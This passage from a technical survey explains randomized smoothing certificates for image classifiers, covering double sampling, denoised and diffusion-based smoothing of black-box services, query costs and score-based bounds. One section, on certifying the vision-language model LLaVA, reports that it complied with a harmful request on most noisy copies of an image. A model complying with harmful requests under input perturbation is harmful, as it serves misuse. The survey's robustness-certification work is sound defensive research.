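2. Blue points whose opposite point is also blue form a pattern that is symmetric about x. Moving x forward brings one point of each pair closer and leaves the other further behind. The pairs that lose the most, on balance, are those closest to x along the attacker's path, so the worst arrangement is a slab centred on x. This gives the other two terms.
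3. The two arrangements don't overlap, so a single classifier can have both, and the bound is the sum.

The certified radius is the r at which this sum equals one half. For p_A = 0.8 and σ = 1, it depends on how many errors have an error opposite them:

| Errors with another error opposite | p_both | p_one | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Half | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
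| All | 0.8 | 0 | 1.27 |

The first radius is the ordinary one, and the last is the radius for a zero gradient. In the middle row, the worst classifier returns red everywhere beyond 1.04 in front of x and in a thin band between 1.04 and 1.28 behind it. Because that classifier has exactly the measured p_both and p_one, no larger ℓ2 radius follows from these two numbers.

Pairs and gradients give different information, and either can certify the larger radius. For the worst classifier in the middle row, the gradient certificate gives 0.96 and the pairs give 1.01. For a fine mosaic with four blue tiles for every red one, the gradient is zero and the gradient certificate gives 1.27. The pairs certify only 0.90, because in a mosaic two errors lie opposite each other only by chance.

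### What the pairs cost and what they gained

Pairs make the estimates less precise because a budget of 100,000 queries gives only 50,000 independent pairs, and because the certifier has to divide α between the bounds on p_both and p_one. With p_A = 0.8 and half of the errors opposite one another, 100,000 queries certify a radius of about 0.99σ, compared with 0.83σ for the ordinary method. If no errors are opposite, the radius is 0.82σ, so the certifier risks losing about 1% of the radius for a possible gain of 20% or more.

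The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the image. It is far lower than with Levine and colleagues' own gradient estimator, but the reduction is much smaller relative to Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator.

Levine and colleagues tested dipole smoothing on 500 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 queries per image, and on 100 images from each with 1 million, giving the ordinary method the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the pairs helped at every noise level from 0.25 up, even with 100,000 queries. On ImageNet, the gains were modest and showed mainly with 1 million queries. Most of the benefit was on images with small certificates, and in the abstract they call the improvement on the two datasets marginal. Such small gains suggest that few errors had another error opposite them. This is consistent with Mohapatra and colleagues' ℓ1 results, which suggest that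 the boundaries are nearly flat.

The largest certificates shrank slightly. When all 100,000 copies are blue, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.947 with pairs and 0.953 without. In one ImageNet test at σ = 0.5, many images appeared to lose more than 1% of their radius, which Levine and colleagues traced to their program rounding each radius to three digits.

### A second noise distribution

Double sampling, the method of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, draws additional noisy copies of x from a second distribution Q and counts their labels to measure q_A, the probability that f returns blue under Q. It uses these samples only for the certificate, and the smoothed classifier g keeps its original noise distribution P. The certified radius is the largest r such that every classifier with the measured p_A and q_A keeps its smoothed label under all perturbations shorter than r.

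One choice of Q is the original noise restricted to a ball around x. To sample from it, the certifier draws noise as usual and discards any vector longer than a limit T. Suppose T is the median length, so the ball holds half of the noise. If the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, blue is about as common inside the ball as outside, and q_A is close to p_A. If the errors come mostly from long noise vectors, q_A is larger than p_A.

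The next table shows how much this can add for a CIFAR-10 image with Gaussian noise and p_A = 0.8.

| Probability of blue inside the ball (q_A) | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.84σ |
| 0.90 | 0.90σ |
| 0.99 | 1.28σ |
| 0.999 | 1.60σ |
| 1 | 2.00σ |

The gain is large because moving x by a few σ hardly changes how far the noisy copies lie from the original image. After x moves by 2σ, about 48% of the new copies still fall inside the original ball. If the whole ball is blue, only another 2% of the copies, from outside the ball, need to be blue for blue to keep its majority.

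The certifier can measure this without extra queries, because the ordinary sample already contains copies from inside the ball. A certifier who fixes T in advance can sort the labels by the length of their noise vectors and estimate both probabilities from that sample. The published method draws a separate sample for each probability.

Double sampling with this kind of noise certifies a ball, as the dipole certificate does. P and Q are both spherically symmetric, so neither probability can be used to determine the direction in which the errors lie. The method therefore lacks the gradient certificate's larger certified radii against ℓ1 attacks and attacks on a single colour channel.

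### Finding the worst classifier for two measurements

Write p and q for the densities of the two distributions around x, and δ for the attacker's perturbation. The paper searches over two multipliers, one for each measurement, instead of over all classifiers. It proves that this dual problem has the same answer as the original whenever both have a solution, so the certificate loses nothing. As in the generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst classifier returns blue wherever

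p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z)

When Q is the original noise cut off at a ball, q is a multiple of p inside the ball and zero outside. The condition then means that the density ratio p(z − δ)/p(z) has to stay below one cutoff inside the ball and another outside. The certifier can find the two cutoffs separately:

1. Choose a radius r to test, and let δ be a move of that length. The direction doesn't matter.
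2. Adjust the cutoff inside the ball until blue has a share q_A of the noise there.
3. Subtract the blue copies inside the ball from the total. If the ball holds half of the noise, p_A = 0.8 and q_A = 0.99, blue copies inside make up 49.5% of all copies, which leaves 30.5% outside.
4. Adjust the cutoff outside the ball until blue has that remaining share.
5. Compute the probability of blue after the move. Because of the symmetry, this takes an integral over a single variable, the length of the noise vector, whatever the size of the image.
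6. If the result is above one half, try a larger r, and otherwise a smaller one.

Each search repeatedly halves an interval, so it finishes quickly. The calculation added an average of 3 to 11 seconds per image, while collecting the labels for an ImageNet image took around 200 seconds.

With a finite sample, the certifier has an interval for each probability and must use the worst pair of values in the two intervals. For a given p_A, the certificate is weakest when q_A equals the value a flat boundary would produce. If the interval for q_A contains that value, the second measurement doesn't strengthen the certificate. A q_A below that value also rules out the flat boundary, because the errors must then crowd together inside the ball, so the lowest q_A isn't always the worst. The paper proves that the worst-case probability of blue is a convex function of the two measurements, which lets the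 program find the worst pair without trying them all.

The program also allows for its own numerical errors by assuming the largest possible error in each integral and using the safe end of each search's final interval.

### One ideal distribution recovers the exact region

The paper's first theorem is that, for any two-label classifier, a single well-chosen noise distribution Q is enough to find the exact certified region of g. The density of this Q is positive throughout the blue region and zero elsewhere.

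The certifier then measures q_A = 1, which shows that f returns blue almost everywhere Q reaches. It can also calculate the share of the original noise P that falls in this region. That share equals p_A, so f returns blue almost nowhere else. The certifier therefore knows f up to a set of zero volume and can calculate g at every point. With more than two labels, the same argument needs one extra distribution for every label but one.

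Double sampling can certify a much larger radius for the classifier that returns blue only inside a ball around a CIFAR-10 image. With p_A = 0.8, the true radius is about 8σ, but the gradient or the opposite pairs certify only 1.27σ. Double sampling certifies the full radius when Q is restricted to exactly that ball.

The theorem gives no method for finding Q. A certifier who knew the blue region well enough to draw noise from it would have little need to query the model, and the paper notes that matching a neural network's decision region is challenging. The result also depends on knowing that q_A is exactly 1. If the certifier collects 50,000 labels from each distribution and all those in the second sample are blue, it can conclude only that q_A is at least 0.99985. The radius in the ball example then falls from 8σ to about 3.2σ, which is still almost four times the radius that the ordinary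 method certifies with the same number of labels.

### Can the radius grow with the image?

The ℓ∞ radius from label counts shrinks as images get larger because p_A, and therefore the ℓ2 radius, stays about the same. The paper compared p_A on 1,000 test images each from ImageNet and TinyImageNet, which contains shrunken ImageNet pictures. At σ = 0.5, the distribution of p_A was nearly the same for both.

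The second theorem gives conditions under which double sampling avoids the shrinkage. It assumes that f satisfies a concentration condition at x, meaning that f returns the correct label at practically every point of a ball that holds some fixed share of the Gaussian noise. It also replaces the Gaussian noise used for smoothing with generalized Gaussian noise, whose density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), with σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k))

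The choice of σ′ keeps the average squared length at σ²d, as for ordinary Gaussian noise. If k is less than d/2 by at most 15, and Q is this noise cut off at the ball, then for large enough d the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

0.02σ√d

For an ImageNet image this is about 7.8σ. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ for any image size, or about 2.5 grey levels at σ = 0.5. The proof requires d to be at least 25,000, so the stated bound can cover ImageNet images but not CIFAR-10 images.

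The change of noise matters because it changes how much the lengths of the noise vectors vary. Moving x by r adds r² on average to the squared distance between a noisy copy and the original image. With ordinary Gaussian noise on an ImageNet image, squared lengths vary by only about 0.4% around their average, so a fairly short move pushes most copies out of the ball. With generalized Gaussian noise in the paper's ImageNet setting, where k is d/2 − 4, squared lengths vary by 50%, so it takes a far longer move to do the same.

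A further theorem confirms that, with ordinary Gaussian noise, no method can certify a radius that grows in proportion to √d when f returns the correct label inside the ball and nowhere else. In that case, the true radius of g grows more slowly than √d. For a ball that holds 80% of the noise, the true radius is about 8σ on CIFAR-10 and 21σ on ImageNet, an increase by a factor of 2.6, while √d increases by a factor of 7.

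### The condition and the certificate are separate

Based on a plot of 100 ImageNet images, the paper suggests that a well-trained model may satisfy the concentration condition for a significant portion of inputs. Taken literally, the condition is extremely strong. The ball has a radius of about σ√d, so it contains every image whose root-mean-square pixel difference from x is less than σ. At σ = 0.5 that includes most other photographs, since even two images of random static differ by only about 0.41. A useful classifier must give many of those photographs a different label, which breaks the condition. These exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the ball, so random sampling would practically never find them, but the theorem requires their volume to be zero.

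The certificate uses only the measured p_A and q_A and is valid for every classifier that fits them, at any image size, whether or not this condition holds. If the ball contains errors, q_A is lower and the certified radius is smaller, but the proof still holds. Only the claim that the radius grows with √d needs the condition.

Sampling error limits this growth even when the condition holds. After 50,000 blue answers from inside the ball, the certifier can't rule out a flat boundary about 3.6σ from x, because only about 0.015% of the ball's noise lies beyond it. That distance is the same for any image size. In the paper's finite-sample simulations, sampling error quickly suppressed the √d growth, although double sampling still gave a larger radius than the ordinary method and gained more from extra samples. In its simulations with exact probabilities and some errors inside the ball, the radius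 grew with d, but more slowly than √d.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments used generalized Gaussian noise for smoothing, with σ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On ImageNet, Q was the same noise restricted to a ball. The program set the size of the ball from the first sample and always made it large enough to contain at least half of the noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, generalized Gaussian noise with a 20% smaller standard deviation worked better as Q.

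Both methods had 100,000 queries per image and a failure probability of 0.001. The ordinary method used all its queries to estimate p_A, while double sampling divided its queries and its failure probability equally between the two distributions. If all 50,000 copies in the first sample were blue, double sampling could use the remaining queries on p_A too, because more evidence about p_A is then more useful than a second measurement.

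The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 test images, first for the ordinary certificate and then for double sampling, using the best of the three noise levels at each radius. The models were trained with Gaussian augmentation, which only adds noise to the training images, or with Consistency or SmoothMix, two later methods designed for smoothed classifiers.

| Dataset and training | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | ℓ2 radius 2.0 | ℓ2 radius 3.0 |
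|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian augmentation | 88.4% → 89.8% | 25.5% → 34.1% | 0.9% → 1.2% |
| MNIST, Consistency | 92.3% → 93.5% | 35.6% → 41.9% | 1.9% → 2.8% |
| MNIST, SmoothMix | 91.9% → 93.4% | 40.2% → 46.2% | 4.9% → 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation | 18.9% → 20.6% | 4.1% → 6.4% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 32.3% → 35.2% | 13.8% → 15.3% | 5.1% → 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothMix | 34.2% → 35.9% | 13.9% → 16.1% | 2.3% → 3.9% |
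| ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation | 33.2% → 35.3% | 13.7% → 18.7% | 3.6% → 5.7% |
| ImageNet, Consistency | 36.8% → 39.3% | 19.1% → 22.6% | 8.5% → 10.4% |
| ImageNet, SmoothMix | 24.6% → 26.8% | 10.1% → 12.1% | 4.6% → 5.3% |

The gains from double sampling are consistent across datasets and training methods, which makes it more convincing in practice than the gradient certificate or the opposite pairs. The paper also reports that double sampling beats gradient-based certificates for the ℓ2 norm, though the gradient results in that comparison come from published curves.

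However, double sampling doesn't raise the best certified accuracy overall. The table compares two certificates only for the same models under generalized Gaussian noise. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* found that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and the ordinary certificate, gave similar or slightly higher certified accuracy than double sampling. Double sampling improved the certificate, but the noise it works best with lowered certified accuracy by about as much.

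In a separate test on 100 ImageNet images, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius for a model trained with ordinary Gaussian noise and smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise. Training on generalized Gaussian noise raises certified accuracy under both certificates but helps the ordinary one more, which shrinks the relative gain from double sampling. A certifier who sees only labels can't retrain the model, so they may get a gain closer to this doubling, though from a lower starting point.

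### More than two distributions

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any number of noise distributions. One distribution defines the smoothed classifier g, and the certifier uses all of them to collect information, still from labels alone. Adding distributions therefore doesn't affect the accuracy of g, whereas increasing σ usually lowers it.

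Uniform noise on an ℓ2 ball shows how much a single distribution can miss. Suppose f returns blue everywhere in the ball around a CIFAR-10 image x. If x moves by 2.4% of the ball's radius, half of the new ball lies outside the old one. The certifier has no samples from that half and must assume f returns red throughout it, so it can't certify a longer move, even if f returns blue everywhere.

Ettedgui and colleagues prove a general version for errors that fill a cone with its tip at x. When the cone is very narrow, almost no noisy copies fall inside it and g is very robust. Yet the gap between the true probability of blue after an attack and the certified probability approaches 1 as d grows. The gap shrinks as the cone widens towards a flat boundary.

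Sampling noise from a slightly larger ball can reveal such cases. Wherever the single-distribution certificate is the best possible, the probability of blue must fall as the ball grows. Ettedgui and colleagues tested this by increasing the noise radius by 0.05 for three CIFAR-10 models trained with uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the probability of the correct label rose. This shows that a better certificate exists for these images, but not how much larger it would be.

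Their main theorem is that enough distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst-case probability. The proof divides space into a grid of small cubes and measures the probability of blue under uniform noise on each cube. It counts only the cubes that are entirely blue, which gives a safe underestimate of the blue region that gets closer as the cubes shrink. Unlike Mohapatra and colleagues' argument from derivatives, this proof reconstructs f itself, so it works for any smoothing noise.

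The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. Halving the range of each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values already gives about 10^925 cubes. The theorem also assumes exact probabilities, but no finite number of labels can prove that a cube is entirely blue, since any cube may contain a small red region that the samples missed.

A certifier who knows the general shape of the boundary needs far fewer distributions. If the errors fill a cone whose tip and axis are known, two uniform distributions on balls of different sizes determine its angle, and the certificate becomes exact. Ettedgui and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that something similar may work for networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, including many common ones. As with Ashtiani and colleagues' witness sets, this reduction depends on an assumption that the certifier can't confirm from label queries alone.

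Such a certificate is also hard to compute, because the worst classifier now has one multiplier for each distribution. With n uniform distributions, its blue region has at most 2^n candidates, or 1,024 for ten distributions. With Gaussian distributions of different widths, symmetry reduces each high-dimensional integral to two dimensions, one along the attacker's path and one for the distance from it. But Ettedgui and colleagues describe finding the multipliers as a hard optimisation problem and leave an implementation to future work.

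Adding distributions never makes the certificate worse if the probabilities are exact, but it can if they are estimated. If a certifier divides 100,000 labels and the failure probability equally among ten distributions, an input with p_A = 0.8 starts from an ordinary radius of 0.79σ instead of 0.83σ. The certificate is then worse unless the other nine measurements add at least about 0.04σ to the radius.

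## Certifying a model behind an interface, and what scores would add

Suppose a company offers an image classifier through an interface that accepts a picture and returns one label. The certifier can't retrain the model or look inside it. Cohen and colleagues' theorem still applies, because it holds for any classifier. But if the model wasn't trained on noisy pictures, most certified radii will be tiny or zero.

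At σ = 0.25, the noise typically changes each pixel value by about 64 grey levels. To certify a radius of 0.5 with this noise, f has to return the same label on at least 97.7% of the noisy copies. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this method on ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on clean ImageNet photographs. The vote over noisy copies picked the right class for 12% of the images, and the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%.

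Noise can also make a classifier consistently return the same wrong label. After smoothing, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on about 10% of images, no better than guessing among ten classes, but 7% of images were still correctly classified with a certified radius of 0.25. The network was probably returning the same class for almost every noisy image, so p_A was high even though the label was usually wrong.

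### Cleaning the picture before the query

The certifier can remove most of the noise before sending the picture. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) had already suggested a noise filter for Google's image service, which would need no change to the model behind it. Salman and colleagues turned the idea into a certificate. For each noisy copy, the certifier

1. adds Gaussian noise to x
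2. runs a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, on their own computer
3. sends the cleaned picture to the interface
4. records the label.

The denoiser and the remote model together form a new base classifier f, and the usual certificate applies to it. A bad denoiser lowers p_A but can't make the certificate false. Any other processing after the noise is added, such as compression of the uploaded file, is also part of f.

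Earlier defences tried to filter out the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the certifier added. The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows how the denoiser works.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers in two ways. The first minimises the average squared difference between the cleaned picture and the original, which requires only unlabelled pictures. The second trains the denoiser so that a classifier gives the cleaned picture the same label as the original. This requires gradients from the classifier, which an interface doesn't provide, so they trained the denoiser with other classifiers and hoped it would also work with the one behind the interface.

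Tuning denoisers on stand-in networks largely worked. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, a denoiser tuned with a single stand-in raised the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 at radius 0.5 from 4% to 31%, compared with 33% for a denoiser tuned on ResNet-50 itself. The missing gradients mattered more on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at the same radius was 20% with stand-ins and 41% with full access. Denoisers tuned to preserve labels left strange artefacts in the images but gave better certificates than those trained only to restore the originals.

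### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues also tested image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models behind them. Each service returned a list of labels with confidence scores, but the certifier used only the top label. They tested 100 ImageNet pictures, with 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25.

Both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than sending the noisy pictures directly. The label-preserving kind was generally better, even though it was trained with only public networks. The results showed that someone with no special access can certify a commercial service.

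The certificates were small, though. With 100 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.50σ, or about 0.375. Salman and colleagues chose 100 copies because of their budget, and certified accuracy rose when they used 1,000 on Microsoft's service.

### Borrowing an image generator as a denoiser

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It is trained to estimate the clean picture from noisy copies at every noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) realised in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that such a model is already a good denoiser for randomized smoothing. They combined published diffusion models with published classifiers, without any further training.

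The two methods scale their noise differently. Smoothing adds noise to x, while a diffusion model expects the picture multiplied by √α_t plus noise with variance 1 − α_t, where t is the step and α_t falls as the noise increases. The certifier therefore chooses the step at which

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

and multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1.0. The matching step has α_t = 0.5, and the certifier multiplies the noisy picture by about 0.71.

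Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model only once per copy, which gives a blurry but mostly faithful estimate of the clean picture. Running the full sequence of steps gives sharper pictures, but it adds fresh noise at each step and tends to add details that weren't in the original, which can change the label. A later type of sampler avoids this by adding no noise. At σ = 1, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 36% to 54%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

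A denoiser trained on many noise levels also works better than one trained only on the level the certifier will use. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, the classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% of those cleaned by a standard diffusion model.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the noise level σ in brackets. The middle row on specially trained models gives the best result at each radius among those Carlini and colleagues collected. Where a paper doesn't give σ for an entry, the largest possible radius and the accuracy on unaltered images indicate it.

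| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019, trained on noisy pictures | 49% (0.25) | 37% (0.5) | 19% (1.0) | 12% (1.0) |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020, fixed model with stand-ins | 31% (0.25) | 12% (0.5) | – | – |
| Best models trained for smoothing, to 2022 | 57% (0.25) | 45% (0.5) | 30% (1.0) | 23% (1.0) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, fixed model with diffusion | 71% (0.25) | 54% (0.5) | 30% (1.0) | 13% (1.0) |

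By 2022, a fixed model with a good denoiser was ahead of every specially trained model at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. Carlini and colleagues claim that it leads up to radius 2, but their table shows a method called DRT slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and far ahead at 3.0. They suspect that under very strong noise, the diffusion model fills in details that belong to another class.

Part of the improvement comes from the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a network with 305 million parameters that was trained on additional data and labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. To separate the classifier's effect from the denoiser's, they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, its certified accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.0% for a larger network trained on additional data and 43% for Cohen and colleagues. The denoiser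 therefore accounts for much of the gain, and an operator who improves the classifier behind an interface may raise the model's certified accuracy further.

Small differences between papers' results mean little, because papers report different figures even for the same method. Salman and colleagues report 52% for Cohen and colleagues' method at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, whereas Carlini and colleagues report 49%.

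Later work has improved the combination of diffusion and smoothing. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing around each cleaned picture and reports better certified robustness than eight earlier methods. The extra round would require more queries from a label-only certifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds training on the hardest cases of mismatch between cleaned pictures and the pictures a classifier learned from. It reports the best certified accuracy and average radius so far for diffusion-based smoothing. A certifier with only labels could apply such training to the denoiser, but not to the model behind the interface.

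### What the queries cost

Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 picture and 10,000 for each ImageNet picture. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies a second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so certifying one picture took about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report a delay of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Certifying one picture would therefore take about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch, or over four hours if it covers a single copy.

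Behind a commercial interface, the number of queries also determines the bill. At an assumed price of one dollar per 1,000 queries, 100,000 queries cost 100 dollars per picture, while 100 queries cost ten cents. If the service accepts 100 requests a second, 100,000 queries take about 17 minutes and 100 take one second. The sequential tests and calibration methods described earlier can reduce the cost and time, but a certificate from labels alone still takes far more queries than a single prediction.

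Queries can run in parallel because no noisy copy depends on another. Seferis and colleagues found that a vision-language model on four A100 processors processed about 50 noisy copies of a picture in almost the same time as one, roughly 1.6 seconds. They warn that this advantage may disappear in a commercial system, where the operator already fills each batch with other users' requests.

An operator who needs certificates only for an audit can do this work once per test picture, but the smoothed classifier also needs a vote for every ordinary prediction. Carlini and colleagues mention ten copies as an example of a small vote. But at a failure probability of 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure needs at least eleven labels to return an answer, even if they are all identical, and more if the vote is divided. Each prediction therefore takes at least eleven classifier calls instead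 of one, plus the denoiser's computation.

### The operator has to deploy the system that was certified

The certificate covers the whole procedure of adding noise, removing it, querying the model and taking a vote. If an auditor certifies this procedure but the company's customers still send pictures straight to the bare model, the certificate doesn't protect them. An attacker can change the bare model's answer with a perturbation well inside the certified radius.

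A provider could run the procedure to offer a more robust version of its service. A customer could also run it without the provider's help, but then only that customer would benefit. Whoever runs it has to keep σ, the denoiser and the model fixed, because changing any of them creates a different smoothed classifier.

Deploying the smoothed classifier also lowers ordinary accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of clean images correctly on its own. Smoothing lowers this to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1. An operator who wants certificates at a radius of 2 therefore has to accept wrong answers on many images that the unsmoothed model labels correctly.

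### From free text to a label

Vision-language models such as LLaVA answer in free text. If every different wording counted as a separate label, hardly any two noisy copies would agree, and no label would win a majority. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model, the judge, to turn each answer into a label. They propose three versions:

- The judge labels each answer harmful or harmless.
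- The model controls a robot and may choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as "gripper-open", so the judge merely corrects spelling mistakes.
- The judge groups answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins.

The experiment described earlier used the first version, with LLaVA as the model and the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 as the judge. On one harmful request, LLaVA complied with most of the noisy copies, so there was no certificate for a harmless answer. A few samples were enough to predict this failure.

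The third version would be the most useful for ordinary answers, but its published algorithm needs a change. It groups answers by comparing each one with those already seen, so the groups depend on the order of the answers. The Clopper-Pearson bound requires every vote to follow the same fixed rule. A certifier can meet this requirement by choosing a reference answer from a first sample, then asking the judge whether each answer in a fresh sample means the same as the reference. The certificate then covers the statement that most answers agree with the reference.

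Seferis and colleagues also correct for mistakes by the judge. If the judge is wrong with probability e in both directions, and q is the lower limit on the share it labels harmless, they use

(q − e)/(1 − 2e)

as the lower limit on the true share. For q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, this raises the limit to 0.944. Like their simpler bound, described earlier, the correction assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. If the judge's only mistake is to call 5% of harmful answers harmless, the correct limit is 0.895.

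The guarantee covers changes to the picture only if the written request stays the same. Seferis and colleagues leave certificates for text to future work. The certified radius is also small compared with the changes many image attacks make. At σ = 0.5, 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.6, which on a 224 by 224 pixel picture covers a change of about one grey level to every pixel value.

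### What the certifier could do with scores

Suppose the interface also returned a score between 0 and 1 for each class. A certifier that uses only labels counts a picture that scores 0.51 for "blue" and one that scores 0.99 equally, as one vote each for blue. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), the certifier averages the scores instead, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest average.

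The simplest certificate uses only the average score for blue and treats it as if it were p_A. Kumar and colleagues obtain a larger radius by also using how the scores are distributed. Let q_j be the probability that blue's score is at least s_j, for a series of levels s₁ < s₂ < … and with s₀ = 0. After a move of length r, blue's average score is at least

Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_j) − r/σ)

Each term is the familiar worst case for whether the score is at least s_j. In the worst classifier, blue's score falls in steps across parallel flat boundaries. If blue's average score stays above one half, no other class can have a higher average, because the scores add up to 1.

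Kumar and colleagues show the benefit with a hypothetical model that gives blue a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. A certifier that knows only the average score must allow for a model that gives a score of 1 on 55% of the noise and 0 on the rest, so it can certify only a very small radius. With the exact distribution, the certifier can tell that the score is 0.55 practically everywhere, so the certified radius is unlimited.

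But labels alone do just as well in this example, because blue wins on every copy and so p_A is 1. With a finite sample, labels do better. The table shows the radii for a two-class model, computed from 100,000 noisy copies at a failure probability of 0.001.

| Blue's score on the noisy copies | Labels only | Average score | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 on all of them | 3.81σ | 0.11σ | 1.17σ |
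| 0.95 on 60%, 0.45 on 40% | 0.24σ | 0.66σ | 1.15σ |
| 1 on 80%, 0 on 20% | 0.83σ | 0.82σ | 0.82σ |

In the second row, scores raise the radius almost fivefold because blue loses 40% of the votes only narrowly and wins the others by a wide margin. An attacker has to move the picture a long way before the losses outweigh the wins. In the third row, the scores are always 0 or 1, so they contain no more information than the labels.

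The first column is for a smoothed classifier that takes a vote, and the others are for one that takes an average. The two can return different labels for the same picture. If the operator deploys the vote, knowing the distribution of scores doesn't enlarge its certificate, because the worst case for a given p_A puts all the points labelled blue on one side of a flat boundary, whatever their scores.

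Kumar and colleagues tested their method on Cohen and colleagues' trained networks with 100,000 noisy copies per image. Using the distribution of scores gave clearly higher certified accuracy than using only the average score, for instance at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25. This comparison doesn't measure the gain over hard labels.

They also found that the certified radius from votes is almost unrelated to the model's confidence. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and low confidence. A doctor using a model's output would want to know both, and access to scores lets a certifier guarantee that the average confidence stays above a chosen level. This guarantee doesn't show that the confidence is accurate, because a model can give 90% confidence to answers that are usually wrong and still have that confidence certified over a large radius.

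### When scores need fewer samples

Scores can also reduce the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that jump between 0 and 1. If the scores hardly vary from one noisy copy to the next, that is too cautious. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, instead use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the measured variance V into account. With n copies, it allows for an error of

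√(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

Suppose blue's average score over 1,000 copies is 0.60 and the scores vary by about 0.02. With α = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of 0.541 and the Bernstein inequality gives 0.580. Treating these limits as p_A gives radii of 0.10σ and 0.20σ. If the scores are all 0 or 1 with the same average, the Bernstein limit falls to about 0.52, below Hoeffding's. The Bernstein inequality therefore suits models whose scores vary little under noise.

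The certifier can influence the variance of the scores by choosing how to convert the network's raw outputs into them. Giving the winning class a score of 1 and the others 0 creates the widest lead but also the largest variance. A softer conversion reduces both. Delattre and colleagues choose a conversion between these extremes and report significantly higher certified accuracy, including for existing models without retraining. A hard-label interface returns only the winning class, so the certifier can't use a softer conversion.

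### What the model's structure permits

Even with scores, the certifier can't prove anything about the bare model f, because the scores can jump at points nobody has queried. A proof would require some information about the network itself.

One useful fact is a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how far the network's vector of outputs can move per unit of change in the picture. If the top class leads by a margin M, then f keeps its label within an ℓ2 radius of

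M/(√2 L)

A lead of 0.5 and an L of 0.25 give a radius of 1.41. The proof takes one run of the model, has no failure probability and applies to f itself, so the operator can deploy f directly. Delattre and colleagues also show that the variance of the scores under noise is at most σ²L², so a small L keeps it low. But computing the smallest valid L exactly is intractable for common networks, and a loose upper bound makes the radius small.

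Interval bound propagation uses the weights differently. It starts with a range for every pixel value and calculates a range for every number in the first layer, then the next, until it reaches the outputs. If the bottom of the range for blue is above the top of the range for every other class, the label can't change. The ranges are often too wide because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. For example, if a number u lies between 0.5 and 1.1, interval arithmetic puts u − u between −0.6 and 0.6, although it is always zero.

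Cullen and colleagues compare how these methods perform in practice. Interval bounds typically need only a single pass, but they require a lot of memory and special training, and work only for some kinds of network. Methods based on Lipschitz constants can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they are less flexible and often certify smaller regions. Smoothing needs many passes but only enough memory to hold the model. Direct comparisons are rare, and the main competition for neural network verifiers covers methods like interval bounds but not smoothing or Lipschitz methods.

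### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security and may even harm it, mainly because altered pictures can have certificates too. They conclude that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

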